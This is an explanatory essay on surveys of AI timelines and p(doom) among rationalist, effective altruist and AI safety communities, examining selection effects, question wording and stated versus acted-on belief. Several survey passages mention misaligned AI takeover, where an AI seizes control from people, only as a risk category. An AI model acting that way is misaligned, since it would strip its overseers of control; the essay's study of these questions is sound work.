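# What existential-risk communities say they believe, and what they act on

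## The communities and the beliefs they are asked about

The existential-risk, rationalist and effective altruist communities are three overlapping groups of researchers, bloggers, donors and readers, strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area and around universities in Britain and the United States. Many of their members expect artificial intelligence to transform the world within decades or sooner, and many think it could end in human extinction. They are unusual in putting numbers on these expectations, such as the probability that AI leads to catastrophe or the year by which some advanced form of AI is as likely as not to exist. They also poll one another often. LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, has an index page called *Surveys* with entries going back to 2009, including general censuses and questionnaires on AI risk.

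### Where the communities came from

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. The second half covers futures that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it was the academic centre of the subject until it closed in April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining staff contracts. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* lists Elon Musk and the European Research Council among the institute's funders.

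Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the field's history into waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and dealt with the dangers of those technologies. The second grew out of effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. Torres is a prominent critic of these communities, but there is little dispute that the field grew out of these movements.

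The rationalist community began on blogs. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and others started writing on Overcoming Bias in 2006 to bring beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky already ran a small institute concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2009 he moved to a new community blog, LessWrong, and seeded it with the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning. According to *History of Less Wrong*, some of the first users came from SL4, a transhumanist mailing list, and many core members stopped posting around 2013 as local life in the Bay Area and other projects took up their time. A new team relaunched the site in 2017. The other main gathering place is the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, which began as Slate Star Codex in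 2013 and became Astral Codex Ten in 2021.

Effective altruism (EA) began with charity. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked at a hedge fund, set up GiveWell to find out which charities do the most good per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. A careers service, 80,000 Hours, was founded in 2011. The two Oxford projects needed an umbrella charity so they could pay staff. MacAskill's *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* says that seventeen people voted on its name in December 2011, choosing "Centre for Effective Altruism" over candidates such as "Rational Altruist Community" and "Big Visions Network". MacAskill expected the name to appear on legal documents and thought the idea was too abstract to catch on.

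The communities have intertwined origins. Commenters on MacAskill's post pointed out that Yudkowsky had used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007, and traced "effective altruism" to the SL4 wiki in January 2003. The communities also had people in common. Ord, for example, was also a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. The organisers of the LessWrong census now ask respondents whether they belong to neighbouring groups. In 2023 about 28% counted themselves as effective altruists, another 35% chose "sorta", and over a third said no, so the memberships only partly overlap. Many effective altruists work mainly on global health or farm animals and have no particular view about AI.

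AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, is where the three communities overlap most, and much of its early money and staff came from them. GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures established Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky helped to lead it until 2023 and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired Daniel Kokotajlo, whose blog post about the coming years of AI had held up well. Kokotajlo broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the forecaster Eli Lifland. These circles are small, so the people who produce the forecasts often know those who fund work because of them and those who answer surveys about them.

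### Credences, timelines and p(doom)

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 20% in an event thinks a ticket that pays $100 if it happens is worth about $20. If that person is well calibrated, roughly a fifth of the things they rate at 20% will come true. Rationalists apply the idea to anything that might happen. A participant in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, an exchange with a New York Times reporter, explained that on this view one can assign a probability even to unprecedented events, such as an AI catastrophe.

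Critics object to the lack of precedent. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* draws a contrast with John Graunt, a merchant who in 1662 used London's death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation. There are no past human extinctions to count, so a credence in extinction rests on argument, analogy and judgement. It still has meaning, since people have to act under such uncertainty anyway, but no run of outcomes will show whether 5% or 50% was the better number.

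An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a defined level. Suppose three people give the following dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Each column shows the year by which the person thinks there is the stated probability that AGI will have arrived.

| | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
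| Ana | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 | 2036 | 2040 |
| Ben | 2027 | 2029 | 2034 | 2060 | 2120 |
| Carla | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 | 2090 |

The 50% year is the person's median, and the 25% and 75% years are the lower and upper quartiles. When people say "my timeline is 2034", they usually mean the median, which need not be the year they think most likely. Ben's distribution has a long right tail, so his most likely year could well be 2029.

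Journalists have missed this difference. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI overtakes people during 2027. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the group released a new model that winter, several newspapers compared the earlier most likely year with a new median, or with a run of the model on median settings, and reported the gap as a change of mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects these reports, explaining that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

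A timeline also needs a stated milestone, the date the forecast was made and the conditions it assumes. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It reserves "AGI" for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In January 2026, Lifland's median was mid-2032 for the automated coder and the start of 2035 for AGI. Forecasts also go out of date quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's dates now assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Members had not previously settled whether to assume this,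 and some had used a different assumption from the one their published notes implied.

P(doom) means a person's probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as an in-joke among rationalists in the late 2000s, without a definition. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* follows the writer Isaac King in distinguishing what people mean by it. They differ on whether to count dystopias as well as extinction, whether to count only catastrophes before a date such as 2040, and whether to include harm done by people using AI or only by AI that escapes human control.

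The choice of definition can change the answer enormously. A commenter on King's post *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagines a man who gives his p(doom) as 5%, meaning extinction. He also thinks it 95% likely that humanity will lose control of its future to AI, and accepts that for the sake of progress. His listener counts loss of control as doom, and so thinks he is fairly relaxed about the risk. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent loss of humanity's potential is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, but people disagree about whether every handover of control would amount to such a loss.

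### One person's uncertainty and a group's spread

Ana, Ben and Carla give medians within two years of each other, but the range from Ben's tenth percentile to his ninetieth covers 93 years, while Ana's covers eleven. A survey that collected only medians would not show this difference.

One forecaster's uncertainty about a date can be much wider than the spread of medians across forecasters. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave mid-2027 as the tenth percentile for the automated coder, mid-2032 as the median and 2085 as the ninetieth percentile. For artificial superintelligence, a much higher bar, his range in January 2026 ran from 2028 to 2165. Kokotajlo's median was around 2030, but he gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. By contrast, in a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety, the middle half of respondents' medians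 for AGI lay between 2031 and 2036. The milestones differ, and a middle half is always narrower than the span between a tenth and a ninetieth percentile, but neither comes close to explaining the gap between five years and more than a century.

The confusion arises partly because "quartile" can describe either one person's uncertainty or the spread of answers in a survey. The lower quartile of Ben's distribution is the year by which Ben sees a 25% chance of AGI. In a survey, a quarter of respondents gave the lower-quartile year or an earlier one as their median. Someone who reads "2031 to 2036" and concludes that the experts are fairly sure AGI will arrive in those years has mistaken the spread of the experts' medians for the uncertainty of each expert.

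Averaging the three people's credences shows the size of the mistake. Ana gives less than a 10% chance that AGI will arrive after 2050, Carla gives 25%, and Ben gives between 25% and 50%. Their average is therefore between 17% and 28%, although each person's median is 2035 or earlier. A government that prepared only for AGI in the early 2030s would be ignoring a later arrival that its own advisers, on average, give about a one-in-five chance.

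The reverse also happens. Three people could each be nearly certain of a different date, say 2028, 2045 and 2090. Their medians would be far apart, their individual ranges would be narrow, and at least two of them would have to be badly wrong. It would then be useful to find out what they disagree about. Where everyone shares the same wide uncertainty, as Ben and Carla more or less do, debate may achieve very little, and it is sensible to plan for a long span of dates.

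### Stated and operative belief

All of these numbers describe stated beliefs, which are what people report when asked or when speaking in public. An operative belief is one that a person's choices depend on, whether or not they would state it. A person's stated and operative beliefs can differ even if they are not lying.

A 35-year-old engineer might put p(doom) by 2045 at 50% and still pay every month into a pension that stays locked until 2055. Perhaps the engineer's operative belief differs from the stated one, and they expect 2055 to be a fairly ordinary year. But they may have reasoned that a 50% chance of needing the money is enough reason to save, especially if their employer adds to it. Or the employer may have enrolled all its staff and the engineer has never thought about it, in which case the pension is weak evidence of what they believe. Outsiders can seldom see whether the payments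 would change if the engineer's p(doom) did, which is what would settle the question.

Sometimes people's stated beliefs visibly line up with their actions. In February 2024, Kokotajlo wrote of expecting to need "the money sometime in the next 3 years", because the chance of AGI would reach 50% around then. AI Futures Project reprints the remark in its history of Kokotajlo's forecasts. Here the AGI forecast directly determined when Kokotajlo expected to need the money, and one could check whether that date changed when Kokotajlo's median forecast later slipped to 2030.

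People's stated beliefs can differ from their actions for ordinary reasons. People repeat figures they heard from others they respect, or answer a survey in a minute and never connect the answer with their own plans. King adds that many people now use a high p(doom) to show that they belong to a group or to start a conversation. People can also act more concerned than they say they are, as when someone refuses to name any probability but leaves a good career to work on AI safety. Philosophers disagree about whether sincere answers or conduct should count more in deciding what a person really believes.

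Funders have a practical reason to care whether forecasters act on their stated beliefs. A foundation that accepts a median forecast of 2033 has reason to spend its endowment within a few years and to turn down research that would take fifteen years. Before doing so, it would want to know whether the forecasters have made any of their own plans around that date and, if not, whether they have a good reason. Legislators face a similar problem when a witness puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, which could justify restrictions that 1% might not. They need to know what the witness counts as catastrophe and whether the witness would make sacrifices because of that number.

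When an employee of an AI company gives a high p(doom) and keeps building AI, the conduct alone doesn't show whether the stated belief is sincere. Outsiders tend to conclude that the number is marketing or a pose, and it may be. But the employee could also believe that someone will build the technology regardless and that careful people should be among those who do, in which case the high p(doom) is a reason to work there.

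## Surveys open to any member

Most of what outsiders know about ordinary members' timelines comes from surveys that people volunteer for. An organiser posts a link, some readers fill in the form, and the organiser publishes the totals. Nobody can draw a random sample, because there is no list of all rationalists or effective altruists, and many people would be unsure whether they belong on one. Each result is therefore distorted by a selection effect, meaning that the people who answer differ from the group they stand for. This matters most for trends, because a change in who answers can shift the results from one edition to the next even if nobody's opinions have changed.

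### The LessWrong census

Scott Alexander started the LessWrong census in 2009 and ran it five times up to 2014. A user called Screwtape, who also coordinates meetups for Alexander's readers, has organised it since the 2022 edition. *The LessWrong Community Census*, the site's page on the series, describes the census's main purpose as giving members data to learn from and argue about. The form usually stays open for about a month, and people can skip any question. AI takes up only a small part of it. Screwtape's *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025) set a budget of 95 questions. Fifteen were for probability estimates, on subjects that in past years have ranged from God to global warming, and most of the others were about respondents' lives, politics and use of the site.

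Participation has varied widely. The first census drew 166 people, and the four between 2011 and 2014 drew between 1,090 and 1,636 each. The 2016 edition reached 3,083, partly because its organisers sought out the "diaspora" of former users who had moved to other blogs. About 300 people answered in 2017, and 61 answered a short demographic survey that a user ran in 2020. After Screwtape revived the census, it drew 186 people for the 2022 edition, 558 for 2023 and 279 for 2024. Some of this variation reflects how much the census was promoted. In 2023 Screwtape asked podcasters and group organisers to announce it on different days and watched which announcements brought people in. In 2024 Screwtape promoted it less, and the number of responses halved.

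The people who answer are unusually engaged. In 2024, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached LessWrong's front page, and Screwtape refused to believe this was true of the site's users in general. About 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, which run to thousands of pages. Only about 15% worked or studied in AI, and when Screwtape asked whether they belonged to the AI alignment community, 24% said yes, 29% "sorta" and 47% no.

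The census's main question on timelines is by what year the respondent expects the singularity, usually understood as the point when AI smarter than people starts to transform the world faster than anyone can follow. The form does not define the term. These are the answers from the last four editions that included the question.

| Census | Respondents | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
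| 2016 | 3,083 | after 2042 | after 2060 | 2150 |
| 2022 | 186 | 2035 | 2042.5 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 558 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 |
| 2024 | 279 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 |

Each respondent gave a single year, so the quartiles here describe only the spread of answers. Medians are the right summary because a few respondents always give absurd answers. In *2022 Survey Results*, the mean of 135 answers was the year 9476. Dropping three answers lowered the mean to 2059 and moved the median by six months.

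Respondents are also supposed to assume that the singularity will happen at some point, and to name the year that is as likely to be too early as too late. Suppose Dana is almost certain that there will be a singularity and Erik gives it a 10% chance, but both think it would come around 2040 if it came at all. Both should write 2040. A median of 2040 therefore does not mean that the typical respondent sees an even chance of a singularity by then. The median may also leave out the strongest sceptics. In each of the last three editions, between 27% and 29% of respondents left the question blank, some presumably because they don't expect a singularity and others perhaps because they were in a hurry.

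The earliest censuses did not tell respondents to assume that the singularity will happen. Some may therefore have named the year by which they saw a 50% chance overall, allowing for the possibility that it never does. For someone who gives it an 80% chance of ever happening, that is a later year, the one by which they think it 62.5% likely to have happened if it happens at all. Differences between the first censuses and recent ones could therefore come from the new wording rather than from a change in respondents' views.

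### Did members change their minds after 2016?

The largest change in the series came after the question's wording stopped changing. The upper quartile was 2150 in five consecutive censuses up to 2016, so a quarter of those who answered put the singularity at least 130 years away. In the 2022 edition, which Screwtape ran in early 2023, the upper quartile was 2060, earlier than the 2016 median.

Screwtape attributes the drop to progress in AI. On this account, there had been few public advances in the five years before 2016, but by 2023 people had seen several years of rapid progress and could imagine a singularity in their lifetimes. This is plausible, and ChatGPT's arrival probably led some people to revise their forecasts. But the 2022 census had about one-sixteenth as many respondents as the 2016 one, and a change in who answered could have produced the same drop. Nearly a quarter of the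 people who answered in 2016, possibly several hundred, may already have given dates before 2043. In the 2022 edition, fewer than 70 people made up half of the answers. If the people who expected AI soon had stayed on the site while others left, the median would have fallen even if nobody had revised a forecast.

There is some reason to think people left selectively. LessWrong carried far more writing about AI in 2023 than in 2016. When Screwtape asked respondents in 2023 for the best and worst things about the site, "AI content" came up often in both lists. Readers who found it tiresome had a reason to leave, and newcomers increasingly arrived because of it. My guess is that both causes contributed to a fall of this size, but the published totals can't be used to separate their effects.

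The census allows a partial check because it includes a question about whether people have taken earlier editions, to which 31% said yes in 2023 and 52% in 2024. If repeat respondents' dates had moved as far as the whole sample's, it would look more likely that events had changed people's minds, although repeat respondents include only the people who stayed.

The stability between 2023 and 2024 also needs care, because the census can reveal a shift of decades but could miss one of two or three years. With 201 answers, even a random sample would only place the median of the whole group between the 43rd and 57th percentiles of the answers, a range of several years. People also favour round numbers, and when many respondents write 2040 or 2060, the quartiles can stay at those years through a moderate change of opinion and then jump.

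### Other questions about AI in the census

In 2023 Screwtape also asked by what year AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do. The median answer was 2030, with quartiles of 2026 and 2035. About 7% answered 2023 or earlier, and Screwtape conceded that people who thought GPT already qualified had a point about the wording. The same group's median for the singularity was 2040, so a journalist could accurately report either 2030 or 2040 as the year rationalists expect "advanced AI". The 2024 survey did not include the question, so there is no trend to report.

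In 2023, the median respondent also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024. OpenAI released it in August 2025. Forecasts of 60% should be wrong four times in ten, so one miss is little evidence that members systematically expect AI developments too soon. A few dozen such questions, repeated over several years, would be a much better test.

AI did not always dominate members' worries. In the 2012 census, respondents picked the disaster they thought most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic came first with 23%, followed by environmental collapse with 14.5% and unfriendly AI with 13.5%, barely ahead of nuclear war. The site's founder had already spent years warning about AI by then. Someone who chose pandemics could still have thought AI very dangerous, because the question asked only which disaster was most likely. A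 separate question asked about the total chance of such a catastrophe, but its answers can't show recent trends because Screwtape corrected its contradictory wording in 2024.

The newest figures are two years old. The 2025 census opened on 7 December 2025 and closed in early January 2026, and Screwtape planned to publish an analysis later that month. In June 2026, LessWrong's index of surveys still listed the announcement without results.

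### Readers of Astral Codex Ten

Scott Alexander's survey of blog readers is far larger. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents, about 5,500 of whom let Alexander publish their answers for download. Participation peaked at 8,171 in 2019. Every subscriber gets the link by email, so the survey reaches casual readers who would not come across a census on LessWrong.

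Most of these readers do not fully identify with either community. In 2025, 13% identified as rationalists, 44% as "sorta" rationalist and 44% not at all. For effective altruism the figures were 12%, 33% and 55%. But the 13% still amounts to 700 people, almost six times the 120 who called themselves full members of the LessWrong community in its 2024 census. The two surveys share many respondents. Of those who answered the 2022 LessWrong census, 48% had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey. Agreement between the two surveys would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups.

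None of the answers that Alexander highlighted from the 2025 survey concerns AI risk. They cover topics such as architecture, crime, long Covid and readers' experiences with ayahuasca. The survey is large enough that it could track opinion about AI if Alexander repeated a question in the same words. It can already detect small changes, such as a rise in favourable views of Donald Trump from 4.3% to 7.4% in a year. However, an apparent trend could also come from a change in the kinds of readers who answer.

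The blog's comments had given Alexander the impression that readers wanted harsh punishment for criminals. But in the survey, 86% wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught for the tenth time. The comments were evidently a poor guide to what readers in general thought about crime. Outsiders could misjudge these communities' views on AI in the same way, since a handful of prolific writers produce much of what outsiders see.

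### The EA Survey and the engagement gradient

The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which is about priorities more than forecasts. Respondents rate listed causes, such as global poverty, animal welfare and AI risk, on a five-step scale. The lowest step means that effective altruists should put no resources into the cause, and the highest means that it should be their top priority. Rethink Priorities converts the ratings to numbers from 1 to 5 and averages them.

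An average of 4 can mean that everyone considers a cause a near-top priority, or that half the respondents give it a 5 and the other half a 3. A rating also doesn't show how likely a respondent thinks a catastrophe is. Someone with a p(doom) of 2% might put AI risk first because so much is at stake, while someone with a p(doom) of 30% might rate it low because they think more money wouldn't help.

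In the 2015 EA Survey, global poverty was clearly the favourite cause. By 2024 its average rating had fallen and that of AI risk had risen, leaving AI risk among the highest-rated causes. The direction fits what happened elsewhere in the movement, but the survey's sample changes between years, as the LessWrong census's does, and its organisers have renamed and split some causes. LessWrong's index also includes posts inviting its users to take the EA Survey in 2014, 2015, 2018, 2019 and 2020. LessWrong users care more about AI than most effective altruists do, so the survey would show more support for work on AI risk in a year when more of them followed the link, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

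The survey's most suggestive finding is that more engaged respondents tend to rate AI risk and other long-term causes higher, and global poverty lower. Respondents place themselves on another five-step scale for engagement, whose top step covers people heavily involved in the movement, for example through a job at one of its organisations.

A survey carried out at one moment, known as a cross-section, can't show whether people come to favour long-term causes as they learn more, or whether those who already favour them are more likely to stay and become highly engaged. Suppose 1,000 people join the movement each year, 400 of them favour long-term causes, and the share among the highly engaged is 70%. This could happen if nobody leaves and 300 of the other 600 change their minds, which makes 700 out of 1,000. It could also happen if nobody changes their mind, but 280 of the 400 stay and become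 highly engaged while only 120 of the 600 do, which makes 280 out of 400. The survey would find the same share in both cases, because the people who left aren't there to answer.

The difference affects how much weight the engaged members' opinion deserves. If people changed their minds after years of studying the arguments, their agreement is some evidence that the arguments are good, though social pressure could have the same effect. If the dissenters left instead, the agreement of those who remain is no further evidence, because they already held the view when they arrived. Jobs can also affect who becomes highly engaged, since people who already care about AI find it easier when donors pay for more posts in AI safety than in global health.

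Rethink Priorities has sometimes asked respondents which cause they favoured when they joined. Many remember favouring a different cause from the one they favour now, and moves towards long-term causes have been common, so persuasion probably explains part of the gradient. But memories are unreliable, and the surveys miss people who have left. Researchers would have to follow the same newcomers for several years, including those who quit, to separate the two explanations properly.

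LessWrong has a similar gradient. After one of the early censuses, a user combined three signs of commitment: years in the community, how much of the Sequences a person had read, and karma (points earned when others vote for one's posts). Among 822 respondents, the more committed expected the singularity sooner and thought humanity less likely to reach 2100 without a catastrophe. They were also more likely to name unfriendly AI as the greatest threat.

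The analysis also showed how the date when people joined can create a false impression that LessWrong persuaded them. Committed members were more often libertarian, but this link came almost entirely from years in the community. Karma and reading made no significant difference. The likely reason is that the earliest members had come from Overcoming Bias, a fairly libertarian blog, and had brought their politics with them. The links with AI beliefs held up when the user left out years in the community, so they were not just due to who joined first. It is still unclear whether reading the Sequences made people worry about AI or worried people read more of the Sequences.

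### Polls on the forums

Between the big surveys, members run quick polls on the EA Forum and LessWrong. LessWrong's index lists the results of a December 2022 poll on AGI and an August 2025 poll on whether to speed up or slow down AI. Members can run such polls much sooner after an event than an annual census. But anyone who reads the post that week can vote, so the sample depends on whom the title attracts. Because of this, and because the questions rarely recur in the same form, a difference between two polls is very weak evidence of a trend.

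Open surveys are more useful for finding out how people understand a question, because voters often explain themselves. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (2026) included the statement that, if animals still exist after AGI, their suffering will not persist. One voter took this to mean that all animal suffering would end, which seemed impossible without wiping out animals, and added that a statement about "most animal suffering" would have got a different answer. Another replied that sufficiently advanced technology could end the suffering without wiping out the animals. The vote count alone would not have shown that the two disagreed partly because the statement lacked the word "most" and partly because they had different views of what technology could do.

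## Surveys of AI safety researchers and leaders

Organisers can calculate the response rate of a survey sent to named specialists, but not of one posted as a link on a forum. Funders and journalists also give specialists' answers more weight, because specialists work on the subject. But the organiser has to decide who counts as a specialist, and many people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe chose that work because they already thought one fairly likely.

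### Surveys from 2008 and 2021

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom circulated an informal questionnaire. Participants estimated the chances that various disasters would wipe out humanity before 2100. The median estimate was 5% for superintelligent AI and 19% for all causes combined. Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers from the totals, although some participants may have left an answer blank to mean zero.

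In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Most were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. He then asked how likely it was that the same loss would result from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The 44 people who answered gave median probabilities of 20% and 30%, and means of about 30% and 40%.

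The answers depended heavily on where people worked. On the second question, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI averaged 80%, and the 22 who named another organisation averaged 28%. Another team surveyed much the same field that year and got a mean of 23% and a median of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, although its question also covered deliberate misuse. Only one of the 43 people who told that team where they worked was from MIRI. If MIRI's share of Bensinger's 27 had been that small, their mean would have been 29% instead of 37%, so the MIRI respondents could account for about half of the difference between the two surveys.

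Respondents also had to decide what "drastically less" meant. Bensinger would have counted the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential, whereas Toby Ord uses "existential catastrophe" only for the loss of most of it. One person who answered 50% to the second question added that the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Some respondents may not have given their real estimates, since a researcher recalled feeling uneasy about giving an honest number in a similar survey.

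Bensinger, who had talked to these people for years, had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would give more than 10% on the first question. Of the 19 respondents in that group, 11 (58%) did.

### The 2026 Summit survey

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. Before the 2026 meeting, the organisers asked attendees about existential risk, AGI and how the community should direct its resources. They collected the answers in February and published those of the 59 people who consented.

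The first question was about the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Nine people gave at least 70%, which helps explain the higher mean. A quarter of the AI safety leaders surveyed put the risk at 14% or less and another quarter at 50% or more, so quoting only the median would hide a disagreement large enough to change policy.

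The organisers did not restrict this question to AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to bring about, and that most of the risk came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if people like us were no longer around.

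For the timelines question, the organisers defined AGI as one or more AI systems that can fully automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts once someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers use them. Respondents' median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and their answers ranged from 2027 to 2045. About 73% gave at least a 50% chance by the end of 2035, and 22% by 2030. The roles include those of builders, barbers and waiters, so an AI that could do every office job might still not meet the definition. One respondent expected robots to be the bottleneck, and would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone.

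Leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher p(doom), but the relationship was weak. The correlation between expected date and p(doom) was −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, even that may be partly chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

The organisers also asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Respondents most clearly wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize lasting power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents chose "more" or "much more". Misaligned AI takeover, in which the AI itself seizes control, averaged −0.14. The organisers found this surprising because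 it was the communities' original worry about AI. The negative average came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it earlier leaned towards more resources.

The wording makes the negative score hard to interpret. Respondents who imagined a larger budget could vote for more of everything, while those who imagined a fixed budget had to vote for less of something and might have picked the best-funded problem without thinking it unimportant. When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, the leading choices included advocacy, policy and US-China relations. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. Respondents may have thought it already had more money than the other fields.

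### Did the attendees agree independently?

When the organisers published the results, a critic objected to how they had reached the consensus. According to the critic, the organisers invited people partly for sharing the outlook common in effective altruism's main offices in Berkeley and Oxford. They then gave attendees memos, some of which came from the most central people in that circle and urged more work on AI-enabled takeover. The critic said the organisers then polled these attendees and reported that leaders and key thinkers in the field agreed. The critic guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and said the exercise mostly amplified voices that were already prominent.

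The organiser who replied agreed that the group was selected, that the agenda included talks on AI-enabled takeover, that some of the most popular memos argued for its importance, and that some people answered the survey after reading them. But the organisers had recommended particular memos only at the start, and soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos about risks from AI that obeys its owners then rose in the ranking, while some of the organisers' picks did less well. The organiser thought many people had answered before reading the memos, but didn't have full data to confirm it. The organiser's main impression from running the survey was that views varied widely.

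I think the critic's objection is right about the takeover result but matters less for the other figures. The votes show that attendees liked these memos, but that is to be expected from a group chosen for its outlook. If a few well-argued memos persuaded 30 people, those people may well be right, but their agreement adds little to the evidence in the memos. It would add more if each person had reached the conclusion alone. The organisers could check the memos' influence by comparing answers submitted before and after the memos went online. The memos are less likely to explain the AGI dates or the risk estimates, since most attendees had probably discussed both for years. Who was invited matters more for those figures.

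Another commenter listed five groups that the Summit might have underrepresented: MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and Anthropic staff. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the sharpest critics from each group had attended, and guessed that the Summit would score neither well nor terribly by that measure.

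Selection affects the survey's dates for AGI as well as its answers about risks. People who expect AGI in 2090 have little reason to make AI safety their career, so few of them become leaders in it. Researchers who worry about AI's present harms but doubt that AGI is near often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. The median of 2033 therefore partly reflects who takes up this work. The organisers warned that the sample was probably skewed towards people who already thought these risks deserved dedicated attention, and that publishing only the answers of those who consented could skew it further.

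### AI researchers at large

The best comparison group is people who build AI but have no particular connection with these communities. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley with its own ties to AI safety, surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at any of six venues the year before. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, 15% of the working addresses. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version in October 2025.

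Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The first was about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%. The second was about the same outcome arising from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third covered only the next 100 years.

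| Question to AI researchers | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI-caused extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Any, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total, yet its median was twice as high. Part of the jump comes from respondents' tendency to answer 5% or 10%, but the mean also rose by three points. Naming a specific way for things to go wrong apparently makes disaster seem more likely, so a difference between 5% and 10% in such surveys means little.

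In a separate question, 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 5% chance. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the median of 5% can't be explained by worried researchers being more likely to respond, even though 85% of those invited didn't. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page, so few people quit when they saw the questions about extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs, which puts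 a rough upper limit on the share who were AI safety researchers.

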